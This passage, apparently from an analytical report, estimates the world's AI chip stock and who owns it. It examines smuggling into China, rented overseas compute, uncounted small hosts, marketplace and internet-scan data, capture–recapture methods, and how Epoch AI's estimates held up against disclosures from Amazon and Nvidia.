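The servers' average value is better evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculate an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit for shipments linked to Indonesia and Malaysia. An ordinary server costs perhaps $8,000, while eight Blackwell chips at $37,000 each, plus 38% for the rest of the server, cost about $408,000. An average in that range is hard to explain unless most of the machines were AI servers.

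Nanos and colleagues value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If all of that was spent on Blackwell servers, it would buy about 216,000 chips, or 545,000 H100e. But some of the AI servers entering China were legal. American rules require H200s for China to pass through the United States for testing, and SemiAnalysis believes the United States is the largest source of re-exported chips. The 40,000 H200s in Grunewald's estimate would be worth about $1.5 billion in complete servers, so legal sales could explain only a small part of an $11 billion total.

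### More chips shipped than installed

SemiAnalysis also says that suppliers have consistently shipped more GPUs than data centres outside China have installed. It concludes that many of the missing chips are in China. The calculation is a residual:

missing chips = chips shipped − chips in known data centres outside China

Installation delays are probably the biggest source of error, since 4 to 8 million of the H100e sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. Companies were buying about 300,000 H100e a week at the time, so Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling equals about two weeks of sales. If SemiAnalysis underestimated the average delay by two weeks, it would find a gap of that size even if no chips had been smuggled.

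A survey can also miss data centres, most likely those of small hosts. If 12 million H100e were running outside China and SemiAnalysis overlooked 5% of them, 600,000 would seem to be missing. The gap has lasted for years, but that doesn't rule out delays or missed sites, since both can persist while the market grows.

The 1.5 gigawatts could include legal chips in storage too. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would need about 0.9 gigawatts if they were running. If SemiAnalysis counted them as restricted chips that had ended up in China, they would account for more than half of its total. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed breakdown to subscribers, so others can't check whether it did.

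The firm has a commercial interest in the claim, because the article repeatedly refers readers to its paid Accelerator Model. Its residual is therefore weak evidence on its own, but is more persuasive alongside Chinese import records of servers that cost $400,000. Installation delays and overlooked data centres elsewhere could explain the residual, but not those records.

Nvidia, by contrast, has an interest in playing down smuggling, because it wants to keep selling chips in China and Southeast Asia. It called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" after a report that its banned B300 chips were in use at China Telecom, a state-owned company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Relative to Nvidia's total sales, that is not far from Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e, which would be about 5% of the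 computing power Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The same chips would be about a third of China's total.

Nvidia also disputes the evidence about Megaspeed, which denies smuggling. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all the missing chips, and Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, said it had "counted every one". But Grunewald cites Bloomberg's reporting that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited did not have Megaspeed's servers.

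If Nvidia is right, the total alleged in Epoch AI's database falls from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e. A newer report could more than offset that reduction. Grunewald cites The Information as reporting that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments that brought about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is more chips than Epoch AI's entire database contains, although some may be counted in both.

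### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies also use many accelerators that never enter China. ChinaTalk estimates that they had remote access to about 1 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is more than its estimate for any of the three sources of chips inside the country. Renting chips remotely in this way is generally legal.

ChinaTalk added up known or suspected projects, then applied a multiplier to account for those nobody has found. The largest uncertainty is how many chips ByteDance uses at an Oracle site in Johor, Malaysia. A single project can matter a lot, such as ByteDance's deal with Aolani, whose 36,000 B200s would equal about 90,000 H100e. ChinaTalk also asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves customers headquartered in China, and none would answer. Nanos and colleagues point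 out that Chinese companies can even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

ChinaTalk's total, including rented chips, is 2.8 million H100e, with an interval from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk author estimated the total from the computing power that Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and got nearly the same number. The two authors compared results only after finishing. Their agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is right to within a factor of ten.

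This larger total measures what Chinese companies can use, and it includes servers that already count towards other countries' stocks.

Some of the uncertainty is about whether chips are in China or are abroad and used by Chinese companies. Megaspeed rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Its 50,000 disputed chips add 111,000 H100e to China's stock if they are in China, but nothing if they are in Malaysian data centres with Chinese tenants. Chinese companies have the same computing power in either case.

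## Why are small hosts the hardest to count?

Small hosts, the operators with fewer than about 1,000 accelerators, are the hardest to count because investigators don't know which ones exist or roughly how many chips they have. Investigators can argue about Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips because they know the company exists and roughly how much it imported. Small hosts include universities, minor neoclouds, companies with a few servers of their own and people who rent out GPUs from home. Subtracting the large owners from the world total leaves about 3.4 million H100e, or 17%, but much of that belongs to companies too big to count as small hosts.

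Some small hosts are new to the business. Contrary Research describes a wave of new neoclouds that includes the shoemaker Allbirds, a whiskey importer, a recruitment website and a TV production company. Other companies in the rental market may own no chips. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts brokers, platforms and aggregators in a separate category. A broker finds customers for somebody else's GPUs, while a marketplace lets many owners offer theirs on one website. In October 2024 the marketplace Vast.ai offered 109 clusters, some in their owners' garages, according to *Amid an A.I. Chip Shortage, the GPU Rental Market Is Booming* (2024).

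Suppose a Polish university buys four servers with eight H100s each from a distributor for $1.2 million and installs them in a rented room in a Warsaw data centre. Nvidia books its part of the revenue under the company that built the servers. If the distributor brought them in through Rotterdam as part of a larger batch, they appear in Dutch import statistics. The university doesn't publish quarterly accounts, and even a listed company probably wouldn't mention such a small purchase. Epoch AI's list of clusters starts at 1,000 H100 equivalents, so it leaves the university out. The servers draw about 46 kilowatts and share the building's cooling with other tenants, so satellite images can't reveal them either.

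Even 1,000 H100s would need only about 1.5 megawatts, less than 1% of the power used by the average site in Epoch AI's satellite-based database. Much larger sites can also go uncounted, even when their owner is well known. Epoch AI estimates xAI's holdings from the company's two data centres in Memphis, which leaves out one in Atlanta that reportedly has about 12,000 GPUs.

### What remains after the large owners

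The table's estimate for the size of Epoch AI's "Other" category is the world total of 20 million H100e minus the identified holdings at the end of 2025.

| Owner | Share of the world total | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 71% | 14.2 million |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | Just over 5% | 1.0 million |
| CoreWeave, including chips not yet installed | 4% | 852,000 |
| xAI | 3% | 550,000 |
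| Everyone else | 17% | 3.4 million |

Epoch AI also says it has no breakdown of who owns roughly a quarter of the computing power Nvidia has sold. A quarter of 13 million H100e is about 3.3 million, but this is not an independent check because both calculations use the same data.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists the main groups in the "Other" category as neoclouds (such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda), government-backed "sovereign AI" projects, companies that buy their own chips, and research organisations such as the American national laboratories. There are at least dozens of neoclouds, and Epoch AI thinks they may own most of the Nvidia chips in the category. Tesla said it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. Sovereign AI accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that year, which at average prices would have bought about 1.3 million H100e, more than a third of the "Other" total.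 Many sovereign AI projects belong to neoclouds, so the two groups overlap.

"Other" probably includes smuggled chips too, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers got them mostly through server makers and smaller Asian cloud companies, not from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. Subtracting its central estimate of 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips leaves about 2.7 million, and subtracting the top of its range leaves 1.8 million. But "Other" leaves out small Chinese hosts, which are counted in the row for China.

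### Why the remainder is so uncertain

Subtracting one large estimate from another makes a modest percentage error much bigger. Suppose the world total is 20 million H100e, give or take 10%, and the identified holdings are 16 million, also give or take 10%. The errors are then 2 million and 1.6 million. If they are independent, they combine like this:

error in the remainder = √(2² + 1.6²) = 2.6 million

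The remainder is therefore 4 million, give or take 2.6 million, even though both starting figures are accurate to within 10%. Identifying more owners with the same percentage accuracy would not narrow this range. If the identified holdings rose to 18 million, the remainder would be 2 million, give or take 2.7 million, and the range would include zero.

The errors are often not independent. The general formula includes the correlation between them, *r*, which is 1 if they always move together and −1 if they always move in opposite directions:

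error in the remainder = √(2² + 1.6² − 2 × r × 2 × 1.6)

| Correlation between the errors | Remainder |
|---|---|
| −1 | 4 million ± 3.6 million |
| 0 | 4 million ± 2.6 million |
| 0.5 | 4 million ± 1.8 million |
| 1 | 4 million ± 0.4 million |

In Epoch AI's data, errors in the total and in the hyperscalers' holdings are probably positively correlated, because Epoch AI calculates the hyperscalers' Nvidia holdings as shares of Nvidia's estimated sales. If Nvidia sold 10% more chips than Epoch AI estimates, the figures for the hyperscalers' Nvidia holdings and for the rest of Nvidia's sales would both rise by 10%. This makes "Other" more certain than it would be if Epoch AI had counted each company's chips separately.

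But the shares themselves may be wrong. If the hyperscalers own 55% of Nvidia's computing power instead of 60%, "Other" should include another 650,000 H100e, which would make it almost a fifth larger.

In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a double count of Oracle's chips. The error had raised the world total by only 5%, but it was entirely in the "Other" category, making that category roughly 30% too large.

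### How much of it could belong to small hosts?

Even an exact figure for "Other" would not show how much of it small hosts have. That depends on how quickly the number of hosts falls as their size increases. The sizes of companies and cities often follow an approximate power law, in which the number above a given size *s* is proportional to *s* raised to a negative power:

number of hosts with more than s chips ∝ s^(−α)

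If α is 1, about ten times as many hosts have more than 100 chips as have more than 1,000. The ratio is about six if α is 0.8 and about 16 if α is 1.2.

In an illustrative example, hosts range from 8 chips, which is a single server, to 100,000. Adding up the chips at hosts of every size gives the share that belongs to small hosts:

share at hosts under 1,000 chips = (1,000^(1−α) − 8^(1−α)) ÷ (100,000^(1−α) − 8^(1−α))

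When α is 1, this formula is undefined, and logarithms replace the powers. The share is then ln(1,000 ÷ 8) ÷ ln(100,000 ÷ 8), or 51%. The table shows what each value of α implies if 100 hosts have more than 1,000 chips.

| α | Number of small hosts | Chips at small hosts | Chips at the 100 large hosts | Small hosts' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4,800 | 250,000 | 620,000 | 29% |
| 1.0 | 12,500 | 490,000 | 470,000 | 51% |
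| 1.2 | 33,000 | 980,000 | 360,000 | 73% |

A modest change in α moves the estimated share of chips at small hosts from under a third to almost three-quarters. Better data on large hosts would not resolve this uncertainty. Even with a perfect list of the 100 large hosts, chance differences in their sizes would leave a 90% interval for α of about 0.8 to 1.2, which is the whole range in the table.

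A perfect list of 1,000 large hosts would narrow the small hosts' share to between 44% and 58%, but only if the same power law continued below 1,000 chips. It might not, because a university that buys servers with a research grant faces different limits from a neocloud that borrows billions. Real lists also tend to miss hosts just above the list's minimum size, which makes α look lower than it is and the small hosts' share look smaller.

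The result also depends on the size of the smallest host. If that host has one chip instead of eight, the shares rise to 33%, 60% and 83%.

If the table's shares applied to the 3.4 million H100e in "Other", small hosts would have between 1.0 million and 2.5 million H100e, or 5–12% of the world total. That would require between 19,000 and 83,000 small hosts if each chip counts as one H100e. Nobody has measured α for real hosts, so these figures show how wide the uncertainty is and are not an estimate.

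### Marketplaces

Researchers have also tried to observe small hosts directly. Rental marketplaces are useful for this because owners with only a few GPUs have to advertise them to find customers. In March 2026 Vast.ai had nearly 20,000 GPUs on 5,000 machines from more than 1,000 independent hosts, according to *Vast.ai Named Among Fastest Growing Vendors by Ramp and Brex* (2026). The number of GPUs had grown by 48% in a year. These hosts averaged fewer than 20 GPUs each, so they are the kind of operator that other sources miss.

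Even if all of those GPUs had been H100s, they would have been only 0.1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The figure also leaves out chips that owners keep for their own use, presumably including most of those at universities and ordinary companies.

Marketplace data are little better for locating the chips. Vast.ai shows customers which country a machine is in but not which company runs it, according to Nanos, Nishball and Patel in their review of the service, *Vast.ai*. When they rented a machine in Czechia and looked up its internet address, they could narrow the host only to two possible providers.

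Some marketplaces give owners a reason to claim GPUs they don't have. On io.net, people who connected GPUs expected to receive a new cryptocurrency. In 2024 the company detected about 1.8 million fake GPUs trying to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. That is more than half the number of AI chips sold worldwide in 2022 and 2023. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* says that the network had reportedly reached over half a million nodes, but that io.net could verify only 120,000 through tests. Protos also questioned the 120,000 figure.

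### Directories of GPU clouds

Published counts of companies that rent out GPUs differ widely. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 providers in November 2025, up from 169 that March and 124 in October 2024. *State of GPU Cloud* (viabandwidth, 2026) listed 588 in July 2026. The number of companies has probably grown, but the directories also use different definitions, and their compilers may have searched more thoroughly over time.

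Nanos and colleagues advertise "95% coverage by volume" of the GPU rental market, but to calculate that percentage, they would need to know the size of the whole market, including the companies nobody has found. The figure also excludes GPUs that their owners don't rent out.

A list of GPU clouds can include the same chips several times. Nanos and colleagues looked up the internet addresses of machines they rented from smaller providers, and many of the addresses belonged to Oracle, CoreWeave or Amazon. Suppose CoreWeave has 1,000 GPUs and rents 300 of them to a reseller, which offers 100 of those on a marketplace. All three companies can truthfully advertise their GPUs, and adding up the advertisements gives 1,400.

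viabandwidth tries to separate these companies by checking who controls the network their machines use.

| Type of operator | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runs its own infrastructure | 375 | 64% |
| Resells other companies' capacity | 76 | 13% |
| Marketplace | 32 | 5% |
| Not yet classified | 105 | 18% |

Only 157 of the 375 operators in the first row also run their own network. According to viabandwidth, the computing power of the other 431 companies in the directory runs on capacity elsewhere. These companies are not necessarily all resellers, because a small neocloud can own its GPUs and use the network of the data centre where it rents space.

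The directory doesn't count chips, because viabandwidth says nobody can verify operators' inventories that way. This is sensible, but it means the directory can't be used to compare countries' computing power. Among operators that publish their locations, 42 have GPUs in the United States and 32 each in Germany and India. By that count, the United States looks only about 30% larger than Germany, but it probably has more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power.

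Some entries are wrong. viabandwidth's *Semianalysis* describes SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind ClusterMAX, as a company that owns GPUs and rents them out, and rates its confidence in this as high. The entry gives the title of SemiAnalysis's review of Vast.ai as the "operating entity", so viabandwidth probably mistook the firm's reviews of GPU clouds for a GPU cloud.

### Internet scans

Scanning the internet for AI models can reveal some small hosts that don't advertise. Most of these scans look for Ollama, a free program that people use to run models on their own computers. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but the computer's owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting.

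| Scan | Period | Hosts found |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos, using the search engine Shodan | September 2025 | 1,139 |
| Censys, before removing suspected decoys | One day in September 2025 | 21,100 |
| Censys, after removing them | The same day | 10,600 |
| insecurestack, using Shodan | April 2026 | More than 25,000 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | 175,108 |

In the same month, Censys found about nine times as many hosts as Cisco Talos, even after removing suspected honeypots, which are decoy machines that security researchers set up to attract hackers. More than half of the hosts Censys first found were in one of Amazon's networks, and most of those seemed to be running at least 49 different services, which is very unusual for a real user's computer. Censys may have found more hosts partly because it searches all ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections.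 Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports that more than a quarter of the hosts were not using Ollama's usual port.

insecurestack (2026), in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, repeated the Cisco Talos search and found 22 times as many hosts seven months later. insecurestack thinks that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama but that this could not explain the whole increase. An analyst who used the two scans to measure growth would still be measuring improvements in the search engine along with growth in the number of hosts.

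SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* has the largest count and covers the longest period. It reports 175,108 hosts over 293 days, but 36% of them appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Internet providers often change the addresses of home connections, so the study may have counted some computers more than once.

Scans give some idea of where people run models on a small scale. By one classification, 56% of the hosts SentinelLABS found were on telecom companies' networks, including those of home internet providers. Under a broader grouping, 32% were on telecom and home networks and another 32% were with hyperscalers. SentinelLABS could not classify between 16% and 19% of the hosts, depending on the method.

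But an exposed host may not have an AI accelerator. In Censys's data, 87% of the running models took up less than 10 gigabytes, small enough for a gaming card, and many could run slowly on an ordinary processor. If each of the 175,108 hosts had one gaming card with a third of an H100's rated speed, they would total about 58,000 H100e, or 0.3% of the world total. A well-run university cluster would not appear in this data, because its administrators would not leave it open to strangers.

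### Research papers and published models

University researchers often say in their papers which chips they used. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts these mentions and projects the total for 2026 from papers published by the start of June. Nvidia's A100, which first went on sale in 2020, has the most mentions, with 15,327. The H100 and H200 together have 9,823, and the RTX 4090, a gaming card, has 6,557. Apple's chips have 998, about twice as many as AMD's.

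These figures suggest that older chips and gaming cards matter much more in university research than the sales data imply. They don't measure how many chips there are, because a laboratory that uses the same four RTX 4090s for ten papers is counted ten times, and a company that publishes nothing is left out. Mentions of Google's TPUs fell by 7%, even though Google was buying many more of them.

Published models are another source of clues. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of which chips developers had used to train about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They searched each model's description, code and research paper, and found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models and no sign of any chip for at least 40%.

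Some of those signs are weak. Ríos and colleagues treat a reference to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as strong evidence, but developers may mention CUDA only to explain how to run the finished model. The survey also covers how developers trained the models, often on rented clusters, while small hosts mostly download models that others trained. A model's description doesn't show how many computers run it, and a model with a million downloads may be running on a million computers or on very few.

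### Gaming cards and second-hand chips

Small hosts also use many gaming GPUs, which are not in the world total. *Vast.ai's 2025 Year in Review* (2025) says the marketplace passed 1,000 machines with RTX 5090 cards that year. In viabandwidth's directory, 158 operators offer the older RTX 4090 and 87 offer Nvidia's GB200.

An RTX 4090 has about a third of an H100's rated 8-bit speed, so ten million of them would equal about 3.3 million H100e, roughly as much as everything in "Other". But most gaming cards are in home computers whose owners use them for games. An RTX 4090 also has only 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for an H100, and lacks the fast connections that let data-centre chips work together on a large model. Counting every gaming card would therefore greatly overstate the computing power available for advanced AI. Some of these cards do run smaller models every day, and a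 count that leaves out all gaming cards misses them, but nobody knows how many are in regular use for AI.

Second-hand accelerators are already in the world total, but when a large company sells old chips to small hosts, no public record shows the change of owner. CoreWeave had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022, and Epoch AI assumes that it retired about half of them in 2023. Small hosts may now be running some of the retired GPUs, or CoreWeave may have scrapped them.

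Old chips are also harder to trace in general. Air Street Press had located 41,208 A100s by July 2026, less than 3% of the 1.5–3 million that Nvidia had probably made. Some of the rest are surely still in use, since 294 operators in viabandwidth's directory offer A100s and 138 offer the even older V100.

Resale could change the number of small hosts much more than their share of the world's computing power. If a tenth of all A100s moved from large owners to small hosts, the chips would fill between 19,000 and 38,000 eight-chip servers. But an A100 has less than a third of an H100's rated speed, so those servers together would have less than 0.5% of the world's computing power. The resale trade may also be fairly small, because demand for older GPUs remains strong and large cloud companies have good reason to keep them running. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave will retire none of its older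 GPUs in 2026.

### Could capture–recapture work?

Biologists often estimate how many fish are in a lake without counting them all. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second sample and see how many have marks. This is called capture–recapture, and researchers could try it with two lists of hosts:

estimated number of hosts = hosts on list A × hosts on list B ÷ hosts on both lists

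If one list has 500 hosts, the other has 300, and 100 hosts are on both, the estimated total is 1,500. The formula assumes that every host is equally likely to be on a list, that being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other, and that researchers can recognise the same host on both.

Some small hosts are much more visible than others. In SentinelLABS's scans, 13% of the hosts accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. Suppose there are 10,000 hosts, of which 2,000 each have a 50% chance of being on any list and 8,000 each have a 2% chance. Two independent lists would have about 1,160 hosts each and share about 503. The formula would give about 2,700 hosts, little more than a quarter of the true number, because the same visible hosts tend to appear on both lists.

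Directories that copy from one another also make the estimate too low, because copying increases the overlap. viabandwidth's mistaken entry for SemiAnalysis suggests that some of its information came from SemiAnalysis's reviews, so those two directories are probably not independent. Failing to recognise that a host is on both lists makes the estimate too high. If researchers in the first example matched only 80 of the 100 shared hosts, their estimate would rise from 1,500 to 1,875. Missed matches are likely where resellers use their own brand names or marketplaces hide which companies supply the machines.

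Capture–recapture could work reasonably well for GPU clouds that want the public to find them, especially with several independently compiled lists and checks of who owns each machine. If the main problem is that some companies are easier to find than others, the result would be a lower bound on the number of companies. Converting that into chips would require knowing how large the missing companies are. They are probably smaller than the listed ones, so multiplying their number by the average size of a listed company would overestimate their chips.

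## How wide are the error bars, and have they held up?

Nobody has published a true count of small hosts, so there is nothing to test those estimates against. Large companies occasionally disclose how many chips they have sold or installed. Amazon's disclosure showed that Epoch AI's first estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips was almost 80% too high. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia's two main chip generations were within about 15% of Nvidia's figures, but Epoch AI had adjusted the prices it used for one generation to fit those figures.

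### Amazon's 1.4 million chips

In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. On 5 February Amazon said that more than 1.4 million had "landed", and in March Epoch AI adopted Amazon's figure. The ambiguity of "landed" could explain an error of perhaps 10%, but not the gap of 1.1 million.

The first estimate relied largely on scaling up from Amazon's two data centres for Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi:

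total Trainium2 = chips at the two sites ÷ (the sites' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)

The table shows the inputs that Epoch AI now gives for this method at the end of 2025.

| Input | Central estimate | 90% interval or assumed range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at New Carlisle | 714,000 | 500,000–1 million |
| Chips at Madison | 320,000 | 190,000–540,000 |
| The two sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips | None given | 70–85% |
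| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips | None given | 60–90% |
| Total | 1.9 million | 1.3–2.7 million |

Amazon's figure of 1.4 million is just inside the final interval. This version of the calculation was made after Amazon's statement, so the match doesn't count as a successful prediction.

If the two sites had the estimated 1.03 million chips, they held 74% of Amazon's total, compared with 58% at the midpoints of the assumed ranges. If the January version used similar site counts, it must have put their share at about 41% to reach a total of 2.5 million. So either the sites had a much larger share of Amazon's chips than Epoch AI assumed, or they had fewer chips than it estimated.

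Both errors probably contributed. Epoch AI took an Amazon statement about "nearly" 500,000 chips in October 2025 to mean New Carlisle alone. Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* describes those chips as spread across data centres in the United States. If Amazon meant both sites, Epoch AI's estimate of 750,000 for the middle of that year was more than 50% too high, even compared with a count from four months later. Epoch AI's reading was still reasonable, because Amazon often uses the project's name for New Carlisle alone.

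Amazon has also said that Anthropic's Claude models run on more than 1 million Trainium2 chips. If Anthropic had about 1 million of the 1.4 million, its share was 71%, well within Epoch AI's range. The two sites would then have held 700,000 to 850,000 chips, and the site counts would have been 20–50% too high. The assumption about the sites' share would have inflated the January estimate by another 20–50%, and the two errors would have multiplied.

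If the site counts were right instead, Anthropic probably had about 1.3 million chips. That would leave only 5% of the total for Amazon's own services and all its other customers.

The lack of visible cooling equipment on Amazon's buildings made it easy to overestimate the number of chips. SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence* forecast just under a million Trainium2 chips at the largest campus. That may have been a good forecast for the finished campus, but it doesn't show how many chips were there in December 2025.

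Factory data would have given a better answer. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. In a chart, SemiAnalysis put 2025 production at about four times the 2024 level, which implies roughly 275,000 chips in 2024 and 1.375 million over the two years. This total is within 2% of Amazon's figure, partly by luck, since chips leave the factory well before they reach a data centre. But the Morgan Stanley forecast had been out for almost a year when Epoch AI published an estimate nearly twice as high.

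The mistake had a much smaller effect on the world total. The 1.1 million chips that didn't exist would have been about 730,000 H100e, or 5% of the 15 million that The Decoder reported in January.

### Nvidia's 7 million chips

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed how many Hopper and Blackwell chips the company had shipped outside China through October. The table compares his numbers with those from Epoch AI's model. The last row counts each Blackwell as 2.53 H100e.

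| | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| All chips | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
| Computing power | 10.7 million H100e | 11.6 million H100e | −7% |

The estimate of the total number of chips is closer than the separate estimates for Hoppers and Blackwells, because counting too many Hoppers nearly cancels out counting too few Blackwells. The errors cancel less well in computing power, since each Blackwell has more of it than a Hopper.

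This comparison requires halving the figure on Huang's slide, which gave 6 million Blackwell GPUs but counted the two dies in each chip separately. Without that adjustment, the model would seem to have missed more than half of Nvidia's Blackwells.

The Hopper result is a weak test because Epoch AI had already used Nvidia's disclosure to set the prices in its model. Huang said the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, which at $25,000 per chip would mean 5 million chips. Partly because of this mismatch, Epoch AI raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025. At an average of about $30,000 per chip, the same revenue gives 4.2 million chips.

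In January 2026 Epoch AI discovered that a coding error had made its Nvidia model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Correcting the error alone would have raised the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI corrected it and also slightly raised the intended prices. Together, the two changes hardly affected its cumulative Hopper total.

The gap between $126 billion and $100 billion remains unexplained. Huang may have rounded heavily, or some of the revenue may have come from servers and lower-grade chips.

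Blackwell is a better test because Epoch AI describes no similar adjustment to its Blackwell prices. The 2.54 million Blackwells in Epoch AI's estimate would cost about $100 billion at the middle of its price ranges. To earn the same amount from 3 million, Nvidia would have had to charge about $33,000 each. The lowest prices in Epoch AI's ranges average about $35,000 for this mix of chips, so the error is slightly larger than the ranges allow for.

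Epoch AI may also have assigned too much revenue to Hopper. Its 300,000 extra Hoppers represent about $8 billion, enough to buy about 220,000 Blackwells, which would close almost half the gap. Rounding is unlikely to explain the rest, because 2.54 million Blackwells contain about 5.1 million dies, not 6 million.

### Other checks and corrections

Estimates for Cambricon held up better. Analysts had put its 2024 shipments at 25,000 to 26,000 accelerators, in line with the figure its annual report later implied. Cambricon was much easier to estimate than Amazon or Nvidia because it had one main product and one dominant customer at the time.

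Most of the available numbers for large buyers are plans. In January 2024, Meta said it would buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, which would have been about 12.5% of Hopper sales, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue implies about 300,000 chips, while Omdia's estimate was 224,000. Meta never said whether it had carried out the plan, so we can't use it to tell which estimate was closer.

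Some of the largest changes to the data came from new advice or from finding mistakes, not from company disclosures. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36% after experts commented on its assumptions. The new estimate assumes that Google switches production to new chips faster and that Broadcom's profit margins are slightly lower. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5% and their total cost by 3%, so the average TPU in the estimate became almost 30% more powerful.

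On the latest figures, undoing a change of that size would lower Google's total by about 1 million H100e to about 4 million, just below Epoch AI's current 90% interval. It would lower the world total by about 5%, roughly the same share as the Oracle chips that Epoch AI counted twice until April.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for Huawei's 2025 output, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, also looks too narrow. It leaves less than a 5% chance that output was as low as the 390,000 H100e implied by Bernstein's chip count.

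There are too few tests to say how often the intervals contain the truth. If an estimator's 90% intervals really contain the truth 90% of the time, all three intervals in three independent tests will contain it 73% of the time. If the intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time, all three will still contain it 34% of the time. The two cases would be much easier to tell apart with 20 tests, because the expected number of misses would be two in the first case and six in the second.

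The tests also use only figures that companies chose to publish. None of them covers smuggling, a whole country or the small hosts, where the estimates are weakest.

### Why the country shares differ

No government has disclosed a figure that could test the American share in the same way. Different methods can be compared if they measure the same thing. The US ownership figure below adds the shares of the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI, and leaves out smaller American owners.

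| Method | United States | China | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of clusters | About 75% | About 15% | 16-bit speed of known clusters in each country, March 2025 |
| Customs and production records | 72% | About 10% | Computing power added in each country since 2022 |
| Ownership data | At least 78% | Just over 5% | Computing power that each country's companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips |

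The first two American figures agree well, but they mostly cover different chips. The world total rose from roughly 9.4 million H100e in March 2025 to roughly 31 million in mid-2026, so companies bought about 70% of the computing power in the customs estimate after the date of the list.

The difference between the customs and ownership figures is probably real, because American companies run data centres abroad. Customs estimates suggest that about 69% of the world's AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 was in the United States, while American companies owned at least 78%. If both figures are right, at least 9% of that total, or 1.8 million H100e, belonged to American companies but was in other countries.

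China's 15% share depends partly on which clusters are counted. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* used 470, after removing planned clusters and possible duplicates. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* uses 482 from the same database, also measured by 16-bit speed, and gets 77.6% for the United States and 10.8% for China, more than a quarter below the 15% figure.

Changing the unit can have a similar effect. Measured in H100e, China's share of the original list is about 10%. The apparent exact match with the customs estimate is partly accidental, because the conversion halves the computing power of clusters that have only a 16-bit rating.

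Using other units would change the estimates again. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity to run agents also depends on memory and communication between chips, so China's share could be quite different by that measure, because it has so many H20s.

### Does smuggling explain the gap for China?

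Epoch AI's ownership figure for China leaves out smuggled chips and about 160,000 H100e from smaller Chinese designers. The smuggled chips are already in the world total, so only the smaller designers' chips have to be added to both sides of the division:

China's share = (1.04 million + 160,000 + smuggled chips) ÷ (20 million + 160,000)

The table uses Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling and the ends of its 90% interval.

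| Smuggled chips | China's share at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e | 7% |
| 660,000 H100e | 9% |
| 1.6 million H100e | 14% |

The central estimate of smuggling closes most of the gap between the two lower Chinese figures. Bringing the share to exactly 10% would take about 820,000 H100e of smuggled chips, a number well inside the interval. But the interval is so wide that smuggling could also have explained a customs figure of 8% or 13%. The two figures are therefore compatible, but this is little evidence that either is right.

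The dates differ too. If smuggling continued at its 2025 pace and Huawei made half its expected 2026 output by the end of June, China would have added roughly 700,000 H100e in six months. Its stock would then have been about 2.7 million, or 9% of the world total in mid-2026. Adjusting for the different dates therefore doesn't bring back the gap.

It is harder to know how many smuggled chips the customs estimate already includes. Smugglers who break American law may still declare the servers to Chinese customs. The Malaysian trade gap that Juniewicz found exists only because China's records include at least some suspicious shipments. If the customs estimate misses most of the others, China's true share is above 10%, and adding smuggling to the ownership figure gives a total that is too low.

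The H200s stored in a warehouse in Hong Kong equal about 2% of the world's computing power in mid-2026. One analyst could put China's share at 9% and another at 11% only because they disagree about whether to count them.

### Estimates that share the same inputs

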